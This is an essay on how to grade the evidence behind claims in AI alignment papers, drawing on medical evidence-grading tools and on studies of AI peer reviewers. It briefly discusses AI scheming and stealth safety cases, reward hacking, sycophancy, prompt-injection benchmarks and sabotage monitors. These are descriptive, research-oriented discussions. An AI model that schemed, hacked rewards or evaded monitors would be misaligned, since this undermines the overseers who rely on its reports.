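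Nobody designed risk-of-bias tools to catch fabrication, so researchers have developed separate tools for assessing trustworthiness. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 checks, chosen through surveys and meetings of experts. Before assessing the risk of bias, reviewers check, for example, whether a trial has a retraction notice, recruited patients implausibly fast, or reported mathematically impossible averages. They exclude any trial that raises serious concerns. The tool has no points threshold, so reviewers have to explain their judgments.

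Such screening can change medical conclusions. Alfirevic and colleagues applied an earlier tool to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews and decided that 95 trials should be excluded. According to *Publishers' Response to Post-Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, this made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six reviews.

INSPECT-SR is practical because it doesn't need patient data, which most published trials don't include. In user testing, the median time to check a trial was 45 minutes, and 37 of 40 testers thought their own judgments were reasonable. Neither figure measures how many bad trials they missed. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against measuring the tool's accuracy by comparing its judgments with retractions, because journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary. Their objection is sound, but it leaves the tool's false support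 rate unknown.

For *Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool*, Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues (2023) collected 120 integrity checks from earlier work. Of these, 54 could be done from the publication or summary figures, 48 required data on individual patients, and 18 could be done without such data but were more thorough with it. They built a shorter tool and gave it to a reviewer along with 13 datasets. Journal editors already knew that five of these had problems, but the reviewer did not know which. The reviewer caught all five and cleared the other eight. With only five known bad datasets, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as about 50%, and some of the eight may have had undiscovered problems.

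Getting the data may be easier than editors expect. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley 2024) describes nine months in which *Anaesthesia* asked for patient data and analysis code for nearly every randomized trial it sent to reviewers. Researchers supplied the data for 59 of 68 trials (87%), although most of the manuscripts had not mentioned whether it was available. Researchers on six trials then reported errors in their own manuscripts, with no prompting beyond the request. Only 24 of the 68 trials clearly came with code.

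Carlisle's percentages come from one medical journal and are weak evidence of how common false data is in alignment research. But an automated reviewer that has only a paper's text is in much the same position as Carlisle was with the 373 manuscripts. It can notice impossible numbers and contradictions, but a false dataset that is consistent with the text could still get a "supported" verdict. That verdict should therefore start at a low tier if the claim depends on data the reviewer hasn't seen. The review should also state whether the reviewer asked for the data and what the authors replied.

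### Study design stands in for quality

The criticisms so far concern how people apply grading tools. Several philosophers raise a more basic objection, that a study's type is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence.

In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), John Worrall argues that randomization doesn't guarantee similar groups. Patients can differ in indefinitely many ways, so chance may well leave a trial's groups unbalanced in some way that matters. Worrall has also discussed ECMO, a technique for oxygenating the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. Before any randomized trial, doctors reported that about 80% of babies survived with ECMO, compared with about 20% under conventional treatment. Worrall considers this strong evidence, yet doctors went on to run randomized trials in which babies who didn't get ECMO died.

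In *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007), Nancy Cartwright accepts that an ideal randomized trial can prove that a treatment worked in the group that took part, but argues that applying the result to anyone else requires knowledge the trial doesn't supply. For example, a randomized experiment in Tennessee found that smaller classes helped children learn. California then reduced class sizes across the state, but it had to hire many inexperienced teachers, and the benefits were disappointing.

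Jacob Stegenga goes further in *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014) and argues for abandoning these rankings. Many features of a study affect how good its evidence is, and a hierarchy gives one of them priority over the rest. Blunt, who counted the 195 hierarchies, argued in a 2015 doctoral thesis that many of the older objections don't apply to GRADE because it adjusts its starting level. Blunt still faults it for concentrating on average effects and leaving out how much, and why, patients' responses differ.

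Jesper Jerkert has asked what it means for one kind of study to be "higher" than another. It could mean that every randomized trial is better than every observational study, which is plainly false. It could mean that randomized trials are better on average, but a doctor can infer little from that about the particular trial they are reading. Or it could mean that a randomized trial is better when everything else is equal, which is much easier to defend but rarely applies, because studies usually differ in other ways too.

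Jeremy Howick defends a moderate version of the ranking in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011). Randomized trials may have unbalanced groups, but so may observational studies, which are also more open to confounding. A good randomized trial therefore rules out more alternative explanations. Like GRADE, Howick gives more weight to observational evidence of a very large effect, which would cover a case like ECMO.

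Study design is only one of several criteria in *GRADE guidelines 1*. Since 2019 the GRADE working group has also allowed observational evidence to start with a high rating if assessors use ROBINS-I, a tool that compares each study with an ideal randomized trial. Confounding usually lowers the rating again, but assessors then have to say what the problem is.

Howick's reply seems right about randomized trials, and it suggests how to treat the check levels. Rerunning a paper's code deserves more trust than reading the paper only if the rerun rules out more ways the claim could be false. In the three-monitor example, it would not have done so. The grader should therefore ask whether any given check would have come out differently if the claim were false.

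### When AI does the grading

AI could make this grading much cheaper, but studies so far have had mixed results. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (2025), Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 2 apply RoB 2 to 100 randomized trials. Its overall judgment matched the one published in a Cochrane review for 41% of the trials, with a kappa of 0.22. Different prompts and the newer Claude 3 made little difference. The researchers concluded that the model could not replace human assessors.

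Lai, Liu and colleagues got a far better result in *Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment in complementary medicine* (2025). Two models, Moonshot-v1-128k and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were at least 95% accurate on 107 trials. When people worked with the models' output, accuracy rose to at least 97%, and the average time to assess the risk of bias fell from 10.4 minutes per trial to 5.9. The two studies used different models and trials, so progress in AI alone can't explain the gap between their results. All of these models are also much less capable than those available at the end of 2026.

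In 2023 Šuster and colleagues also trained a model to predict GRADE ratings, using ratings from Cochrane reviews. It was fairly good at predicting when reviewers had rated evidence down for risk of bias or imprecision, but it did poorly on inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias. Judging the last three often requires comparing several studies or knowing about evidence that isn't in the report.

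Such scores are hard to interpret when the human ratings are themselves unreliable. Claude 2's kappa of 0.22 is low, but the four experienced raters in the 2020 study by Minozzi and colleagues reached only 0.16 among themselves. The trials were different, and the published Cochrane judgments may be more careful than a single rater's, so this doesn't show that Claude 2 was as good as an expert. But when the model disagrees with a human rating, the model isn't necessarily wrong.

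High agreement with human raters can mislead as well. A model that reproduced human RoB 2 ratings perfectly would also have given the best rating to two of the 35 worst trials at *Anaesthesia*. A better test for an AI grader uses cases whose faults are already known, as Hunter and colleagues did.

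## Splitting a safety paper into claims and choosing a check for each

GRADE rates each outcome of a trial separately. The claims in an alignment paper also need to be rated separately, and there are usually far more of them than a trial has outcomes. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer that lists a paper's claims and gives a verdict on each. To test it, annotators completed full lists of the claims in 60 papers, 7,300 in total, or about 120 per paper.

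The annotators also judged selected claims in 240 other papers. The whole set included 52 papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted. In these, the annotators found 988 claims supported and 430 flawed or questioned. In 52 papers that ICLR had rejected, they found 704 supported and 603 flawed or questioned. The sample favored papers with many complaints from human reviewers, so these numbers don't measure how common errors are. But both groups contained many supported and many doubtful claims, so acceptance alone is not a reliable guide to whether a particular claim is sound.

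Replication projects have the same problem when they report a success rate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* covers 274 claims from 164 papers. The replications succeeded for 151 claims (55%) but only 80.8 papers (49%). The paper count has a decimal because a paper with several claims can replicate in part.

How finely to split a paper is partly a matter of taste. Yue and colleagues split a statement whenever its parts need different evidence or could get different verdicts. By that rule, the earlier sentence about the three monitors becomes two claims, one about arithmetic and one about the monitors. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses only three to six main claims per paper and ties each criticism to one of them. An AI model labeled 23,215 criticisms of ICLR submissions for that study, and its labels agreed with human experts' labels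 about as well as the experts agreed with each other. About 55% of the criticisms rested on correct premises, but half of those did not seriously threaten any main claim. A reviewer could sensibly combine the two approaches by listing the main claims first and then splitting each until every part needs only one kind of check.

The list of claims can have gaps. In a study by Yue and colleagues, graduate students with reviewing experience found 68% of the claims in a pooled list, and FactReview found 88%. The pool contained only claims that the students or FactReview had found, so neither figure accounts for claims that both missed. A review should therefore include its list of claims so that authors can point out what is missing.

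### Four kinds of claim

*Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) sorts claims into four kinds. Its examples come from AI audits of 50 papers on optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of something. The audits produced 1,105 candidate findings, which experts had not yet confirmed.

To check a theoretical claim that a theorem follows from its assumptions, the reviewer can go through the proof, look for counterexamples or write a formal proof. One audit reported a counterexample with three variables, for which a published theorem's conclusion became 0 ≥ 2. If the theorem passes these checks, a person still has to judge what it means and where it applies.

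A numerical claim is a claim that the experiments gave a certain result. To check it, the reviewer compares the paper with its code, reruns the experiment and tries it under harder conditions. One paper claimed that its method was 2.5 times as fast as another, but the factor calculated in the audit from the paper's own timing data was 1.32. People still need to decide whether the experiment was sensible.

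Some claims compare a paper with the literature, for example by calling a method the first of its kind. The reviewer searches for earlier work and quotes the relevant passages. A single earlier paper can refute such a claim, but a search that finds nothing only makes it more plausible. Experts may also disagree about whether an older method is equivalent.

Lastly, authors claim that their work is significant. Udell would let AI collect background for assessing this claim but not score it, because people should decide questions of importance and taste.

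### From a safety proxy to safety

Alignment papers often depend on a further kind of claim, an inference from a safety proxy to the safety property itself. If a paper reports that a model scored 95% on an honesty benchmark and concludes that the model is honest, the score is a numerical claim and the conclusion is an inference. That inference may involve several steps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which researchers first turn an abstract idea into test scenarios and then reduce the model's answers to a number. In that survey, 68% of the benchmarks test only single, isolated exchanges, although people increasingly use AI for long tasks.

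Two reasonable proxies can give opposite impressions of a model's safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 18 models on several safety benchmarks for AI agents. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score (0.89, where 1 is safest) on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but the second-worst (0.32) on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. GPT-4.1-nano had the best score on InjecAgent (0.94) but only 0.42 on AgentHarm.

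Wang and colleagues don't consider either benchmark invalid, since the two measure different behaviors. They also found that AgentHarm scores correlated fairly well (0.72) with those on a separate test of harmful requests, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. A proxy may therefore be a decent guide to closely related behavior but a poor guide to safety in general. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of five other benchmarks, which worked well for concrete categories of harm but much less well for harms that depend on norms or context.

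*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which helps explain why this inference is so hard to check. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people easily recognize a bus in a picture, though hardly anyone could define exactly what makes a picture show one. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgment is systematically wrong. Many 19th-century physicists, for example, accepted that light traveled through an invisible ether, although they had little evidence for it.

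Bowkis and colleagues regard inferring alignment from proxies as a difficult fuzzy judgment. Researchers who want a more capable model can measure capability fairly directly and try again if it falls short. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm, but they can't safely give it that chance. They have to test something else and judge how much they can infer from the results.

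Rerunning the experiment doesn't show whether the honesty score tracks honesty, because even a hundred reruns would only measure the score more precisely. A formal proof doesn't help either, since it would need a premise connecting the score to honesty, and that premise is what is in doubt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that detecting a gap between a proxy and its target requires measuring both. Doctors who use calcium levels as a proxy in kidney disease can eventually count fractures, but nobody wants to wait for the worst alignment failures to happen in order to count them.

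This problem affects some safety properties more than others. Developers can measure flattery in real conversations, for example, and once they do, the claim that a model rarely flatters its users becomes an ordinary numerical one.

Where direct measurement is impossible, reviewers can still examine the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of one such argument, which took six people about four person-months. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The evidence came from proxy tasks that tested the model's stealth and situational awareness. The argument also relied on the premise that a model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the best humans, because ordinary oversight would stop anything less.

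The reviewers challenged that premise with two historical cases. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth. However, both were accidents rather than sabotage, and the Knight Capital loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike case is still a real problem for the premise, because it shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage. The reviewers found this problem by reading and thinking, and repeating DeepMind's tests would not have revealed it.

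### The ceiling rule

These differences suggest that each kind of claim has a ceiling, the highest check level that can support it. This rule is a proposal, not an established standard. As before, a check supports a claim only if it would have come out differently had the claim been false. Rerunning an honesty benchmark can't support the conclusion that the model is honest, because a dishonest model could get the same score.

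The table applies the rule to Udell's four kinds of claim and to two others that matter in alignment papers.

| Kind of claim | Best available check | Ceiling | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem follows from its assumptions | A proof that a computer checks | Formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the paper's |
| An experiment gives a certain result | Rebuilding the experiment | Recomputation | Whether the experiment was well designed |
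| The paper describes its code or data correctly | Comparing the text with the files | Audit | Which differences matter |
| The work is new, or an earlier paper supports it | Searching and quoting the literature | Textual review | Whether two ideas are equivalent |
| A proxy result shows that a system is safe | Looking for gaps and counterexamples in the argument | Textual review | Whether the proxy is close enough to the property |
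| The work is important | None | No verdict | All of it |

A claim with a low ceiling can still be settled. An audit can completely settle whether a paper gives the right learning rate, so that claim doesn't need a higher level of check. But for the inference from a proxy, even the highest available level may leave a great deal of doubt.

The ceiling limits only "supported" verdicts. If a model with a perfect honesty score later lies to customers, a reviewer can use the logs to refute the claim that it is honest in use, and the "flawed" verdict is then based on an audit.

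A paper's headline claim often has a lower ceiling than its results, because it depends on both the results and an inference from them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a benchmark result is real and, independently, a 50% chance that the benchmark tracks the safety property. The chance that both are true is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If a reviewer rebuilds the experiment and becomes 99% sure of the result, that chance rises only to 49.5%, and further reruns cannot raise it above 50%. The headline claim should therefore get the lowest ceiling among the steps it depends on.

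Abstracts make this worse by widening the claim. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluation papers generalize from particular models to AI as a whole. A paper might test one small, outdated model on medical cases and conclude that language models fail at diagnosis. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting such overstatement, notes that these claims are rarely outright false but often go further than the evidence. A reviewer who has confirmed every number in a results table still needs to grade the abstract's claim separately.

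### One study, four claims

The study in which AI agents devised ways to reduce ten alignment failures contains several of these kinds of claim. It has appeared under two titles that make different claims. One limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The other, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), drops that limit and adds "reliably".

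For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model that exhibited it and set five agents to work in parallel, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and for each of them the researchers calculated

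share of gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score).

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.85 would close 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method got no credit unless it improved all of them. They also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For almost every failure, the gains also appeared in Petri, a test in which another AI invents conversations to provoke the bad behavior. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

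**The top method beats the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.** This is a numerical result, so the strongest available check is to recompute it. The researchers released their code and benchmarks, and training ten small models for half an hour each takes little compute. Luck is unlikely to explain the result. If training did nothing and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would rise only about once in 1,000 attempts. A reviewer has to rerun the methods that scored highest on the visible benchmarks, because the claim is about those. For Petri and the larger models, the researchers instead picked whichever leading method did best on the hidden benchmark.

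It also matters how much each hidden benchmark differed from what the agents were optimizing. For prompt injection, it was InjecAgent, which put the model in a new setting with tools. For power seeking, it was unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already optimizing. A successful rerun would confirm the gains on these ten tests, but how far the gains generalize beyond them is a separate claim.

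**The written method matches the code.** Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and an AI monitor compared the description with the code. The strongest check possible for this claim is an audit. Retraining the model wouldn't test it, because code that differs from its description can still run well.

**The best AI method beats the best human idea.** The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the failures, and the best AI method outscored the best human idea on all seven. A reviewer can recompute the scores, but Chen and colleagues warn that the AI figure is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the highest score would be expected to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. For power seeking, the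 agents made 162 attempts, while people contributed one idea.

A reviewer can remove this bias by retraining the winning method several times with new random seeds and averaging the results. The other caveat is that the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not improve them, whereas the agents could. Fixing that would take a different experiment, not a rerun. The claim that these methods outscored these ideas therefore has a ceiling of recomputation, but the broader claim that AI agents are better than experienced researchers at this work has a ceiling of textual review. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison.

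**Automating this kind of research may soon be practical.** The study offers some good evidence for this. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. In a separate experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues also argue that their task avoids the worst of the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, because they use a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, to judge whether a fix works.

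That is true of the scores. But the research is only useful for alignment if better scores mean fewer failures in real use, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are "only proxies for deployment misalignment". The strongest check available for that claim is therefore textual review. The claim is cautiously worded, and a reviewer could reasonably mark it as supported, but that verdict would still be a judgment about an argument even if every experiment were rerun perfectly.

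A careful reader can find fault with one sentence in the same paper without running anything. The abstract states that the methods work "while preserving general capability". According to the appendix, scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The check for lost capability would generally miss drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop was statistically clear on its own, but a drop in all ten is hard to attribute to noise. The abstract of the web version by Chen and colleagues uses "largely preserving", which is closer to the evidence.

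### Sorting claims by what authors disclose

Another way to sort safety claims is by how much evidence outsiders can see. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose this for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. They distinguish descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, such as the claim that a model is safe enough to release. Authors whose papers make normative claims about the most capable models would list each safety claim, state which version of the system they tested and under what conditions, and assign the claim to a disclosure tier:

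- **Public (T1):** Anyone can get the prompts, code and other materials needed to rerun the test. The claim can have full empirical support.
- **Controlled (T2):** Publication would be risky, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the materials. The claim can have strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted (T3):** Even confidential review is impossible. The claim can provide context, but it can't justify releasing a model.

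One paper can include all three. In an invented example, a model's score on a public set of questions about weapons is T1, a claim that it stays below a danger threshold on a secret set is T2, and a report of 90 days without worsening incidents is T3. Even public evidence needs checking, since the T1 claim here describes a rise in the refusal rate from 71% to 94% as a reduction.

The plan has practical limits. Few people are qualified to sit on the panel, and some of them have ties to the companies under review. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss these limits and suggest barring reviewers who have recently worked with a paper's authors and starting with at most five papers a year.

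The disclosure tier determines which checks a reviewer can run now, while the ceiling is the most that any check could achieve with full access. A public benchmark score can be weak evidence that a model is safe, so T1 shouldn't raise the ceiling of a normative claim. A reviewer is limited by whichever is lower. For instance, the experiment on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 has a ceiling of recomputation, but an outside reviewer without access to that version can only read about it.

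## Textual review: what reading a paper can establish

A textual reviewer has only the paper and other published work, but can still make several useful checks. The simplest is for consistency. If an abstract gives a model's accuracy as 91% and the results table gives 87%, at least one of them is wrong. The reviewer can also redo arithmetic, such as by checking whether the shares in a table add up to 100%. Using a script for this still counts as textual review if the script uses only numbers printed in the paper.

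Judging the design is harder. The reviewer asks whether the experiment had a suitable comparison, whether it included enough tests, and whether it would have come out differently if the claim were false. To check citations, the reviewer opens the cited papers and looks for the statements attributed to them. The reviewer also compares the conclusion with the results. A monitor that catches sabotage in one coding environment may not catch it elsewhere, so an abstract that leaves out the environment overstates the result.

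Some researchers have found that AI reviews of papers beat those of well-paid experts, while others have found that AI reviewers miss most errors. Both can be true, because the researchers measured different things. Suppose a review clearly explains two of a paper's ten serious errors and makes no false accusations. It has 100% precision but only 20% recall, and the author may well prefer it to a rambling review by an expert.

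### Readers often prefer AI reviews

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) has the most favorable result. The study used 124 papers submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review drafts before the authors send them to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then judged the AI and human reviews blind.

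The AI reviews beat the human reviews by wide margins on every criterion. They cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often. AI judges may favor text written by AI, so King and Worthington also asked former journal editors to judge a sample of the pairs. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

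The result is impressive, but it concerns which review is better. The comparison didn't start from a list of known errors, so it gives no estimate of how many errors either kind of reviewer missed. rapidPeer also asks its reviewers to help authors revise their drafts, which is a somewhat different job from finding mistakes.

Other comparisons have been mixed. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written the reviews, and the AI reviews scored higher on five of seven criteria.

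The largest deployment of AI review so far was at AAAI-26. The conference received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). It sent 22,977 for full review and added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each. This shows that AI review is practical at a very large scale, but the conference's survey measured satisfaction, not accuracy.

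### Most AI criticisms are correct

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms instead of whole reviews. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. For each criticism, a scientist in the paper's subfield judged whether it was correct and clearly stated, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

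On average, 60.0% of the criticisms by the best AI reviewer, GPT-5.2, passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated highest on each paper. On correctness alone, the order was different:

| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct |
|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% |

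As a baseline, even the best human reviewers of papers in good journals were wrong or unclear about 8% of the time, and the lowest-rated about 21% of the time. The AI reviewers did better overall because their correct criticisms were more often important.

The ratings behind these percentages are not a perfect standard, because two scientists rating the same criticism disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time. The AI reviewers were also limited to five criticisms per paper, which probably helped them by keeping out weak ones. They could also open the code that came with 74% of the papers, so some of their work was closer to an audit.

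Kim and colleagues disagree with King and Worthington about whether AI makes more false criticisms than good human reviewers. King and Worthington tested a newer model on different kinds of papers, which may fully explain the disagreement. But they also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscript, and this check can miss errors because a criticism can describe a manuscript accurately and still be wrong about what is normal in the field. Kim and colleagues found that a poor grasp of a subfield's methods was one of the three main causes of incorrect AI criticisms, along with losing track of long papers and making too much of minor issues.

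A correctness rate also doesn't measure what a reviewer left out. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, and a second human reviewer raised 26% of them. Two competent reviewers of the same paper mostly complain about different things, so a list of human complaints is a poor substitute for a list of the paper's errors.

### How many errors reviewers find

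Planting errors avoids this problem, because the researchers know what there is to find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all newer than the models' training data. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a second decimal place that differs between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Three AI models from different companies then voted on whether each review had spotted each error.

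The researchers gave each of three models two sets of instructions. The short set was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long set was 978 lines. The table shows the share of planted errors the models found in the machine learning papers, which are the closer match to alignment research. "General" errors include typos, phantom evidence and contradictions between the abstract and the body.

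| Model and instructions | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short | 29% | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, long | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 13% | 56% | 40% | 67% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long | 58% | 84% | 78% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 0% | 4% | 11% | 29% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long | 27% | 58% | 62% | 58% | 51% |

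The best check found 81% of the errors, but the same kind of check with a different model and a less careful prompt found 11%. Two reviewers fine-tuned on review data found under 3% of the errors in their own field. Knowing that an AI reviewed a paper is therefore almost useless unless the review names the model and includes the prompt.

A grader should judge a reviewer by the log of what it did rather than by the tools it had, because it may not have used them. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a coding agent that could run scripts and download papers. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 multi-line scripts for the astrophysics papers and found 91% of the numerical errors. With the short instructions and the same model and tools, it wrote none and found 42%. Even with the long instructions, it never downloaded a cited paper.

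Citation errors were the hardest to find in both fields. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of them, and no other system found more than 27%. Zubeldia's team built Skepthical to open the cited papers every time. Opening the papers made no clear difference in machine learning, probably because the models had already been trained on much of the literature. An alignment paper that cites work from last month is likely to be closer to the astrophysics case.

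The team also measured false alarms by having the systems review clean copies. For the three models with long instructions, between 11.5% and 22.7% of the complaints about the clean machine learning papers were clearly false. Across the main systems, 67% of complaints about mathematics were false in machine learning and 30% in astrophysics, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. So if a textual review reports an error in a derivation, somebody should work through the derivation before marking the claim as flawed.

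The study is small, and AI did nearly all of the judging, with a human check of only one paper. It also does not cover weak experiments, missing controls or questionable interpretations, which often matter most in an alignment paper.

#### Design, reasoning and omissions

AI reviewers seem to do worse on those. Hamroun took 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each. Four models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. The models also differed in harshness. Before any flaw was added, one recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another did so for all 200. Hamroun treats those recommendations as false alarms, which is a little unfair, since a published article can still have real problems.

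For *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used AI to insert errors into papers that leading conferences had chosen for oral presentation, with an average of more than ten valid errors per paper. GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors when it read each paper in a single pass, and about 62% when it read section by section with a summary of the whole paper. Explicit inconsistencies were easier to find than subtle over-claiming. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a similar benchmark of 713 papers with one error each. This is arguably a closer match to a good paper with one fatal mistake, because a reviewer who lists many complaints is less likely to hit the planted error by luck.

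Automated reviewers are particularly weak at detecting faulty reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, found that planting flaws in the logic connecting a paper's results to its conclusions had no significant effect on the reviews. *ProReviewer* (2026) later tested seven systems on 115 papers from the same dataset, and the best system mentioned the planted flaw in 27% of the papers. Those systems ran on open models, some of them quite small, so the strongest models at the end of 2026 would probably do better, though it is unclear by how much.

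Omissions may be the hardest errors to detect. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. Deletions are probably harder to catch than false numbers because they often don't contradict anything else in the paper. If alignment researchers ran an experiment six times and reported only the best run, their paper may contain no sign of the other five.

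#### Real errors and human reviewers

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* by using 245 papers whose authors had withdrawn them and explained the mistake. Each model could list up to five problems per paper. OpenAI's o3 did best of the five models tested, naming the mistake the authors had explained in 48.2% of the papers. But only 29.5% of the problems it listed were rated as real by both AI judges that checked them.

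These models date from mid-2025, and both figures would surely be higher now. The study still shows how much the result depends on the judge. The hit rate would have been 80.4% if Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had judged whether o3 found the right mistake, and 50.2% if o3 had been the only judge.

Human reviewers miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses (25%), and 16% of the reviewers found none. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors (29%). The papers and errors differed from those used to test AI reviewers, so the results can't be compared directly, but a good AI reviewer plausibly finds more than a typical human one. That is a reason to use AI reviewers, but not to believe a claim just because a human or AI reviewer didn't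 object to it.

These results are a problem for alignment research because the inference from a safety proxy to actual safety can be checked no more strongly than by textual review, and over-claiming and bad reasoning are among the things AI reviewers are worst at noticing. They are best at checking numbers, which an audit or a recomputation could check more thoroughly.

### Reviews of alignment papers

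Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, tested AI reviewers on 48 alignment and safety papers submitted to three leading machine learning conferences. Half of the papers were accepted. The official reviews contained 670 concerns. Area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, treated 79 of these as decisive reasons for rejection.

Three of the review systems ran on Claude Opus. On the rejected papers, two of them raised 44% of the official concerns and the third raised 17%. All three also had trouble judging how serious a concern was. On the accepted papers, they rated between 36% and 49% of their own concerns as serious enough to justify rejection, though the area chairs had not treated any concern about those papers as that serious.

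Some of this gap comes from the method. Accepted papers were counted as having no decisive problem, even if the area chair had overlooked one, and Jin had to infer how serious each concern was from the wording of the review. The systems also read the final versions of accepted papers, after some problems had been fixed. Many of the concerns that only the AI raised were legitimate. Even so, a reader who rejected every paper in which these reviews reported a "fatal" problem would reject many good papers. A grader should record what the reviewer found separately from how much the reviewer thinks it matters, because a reviewer may be right about a problem but wrong about its importance.

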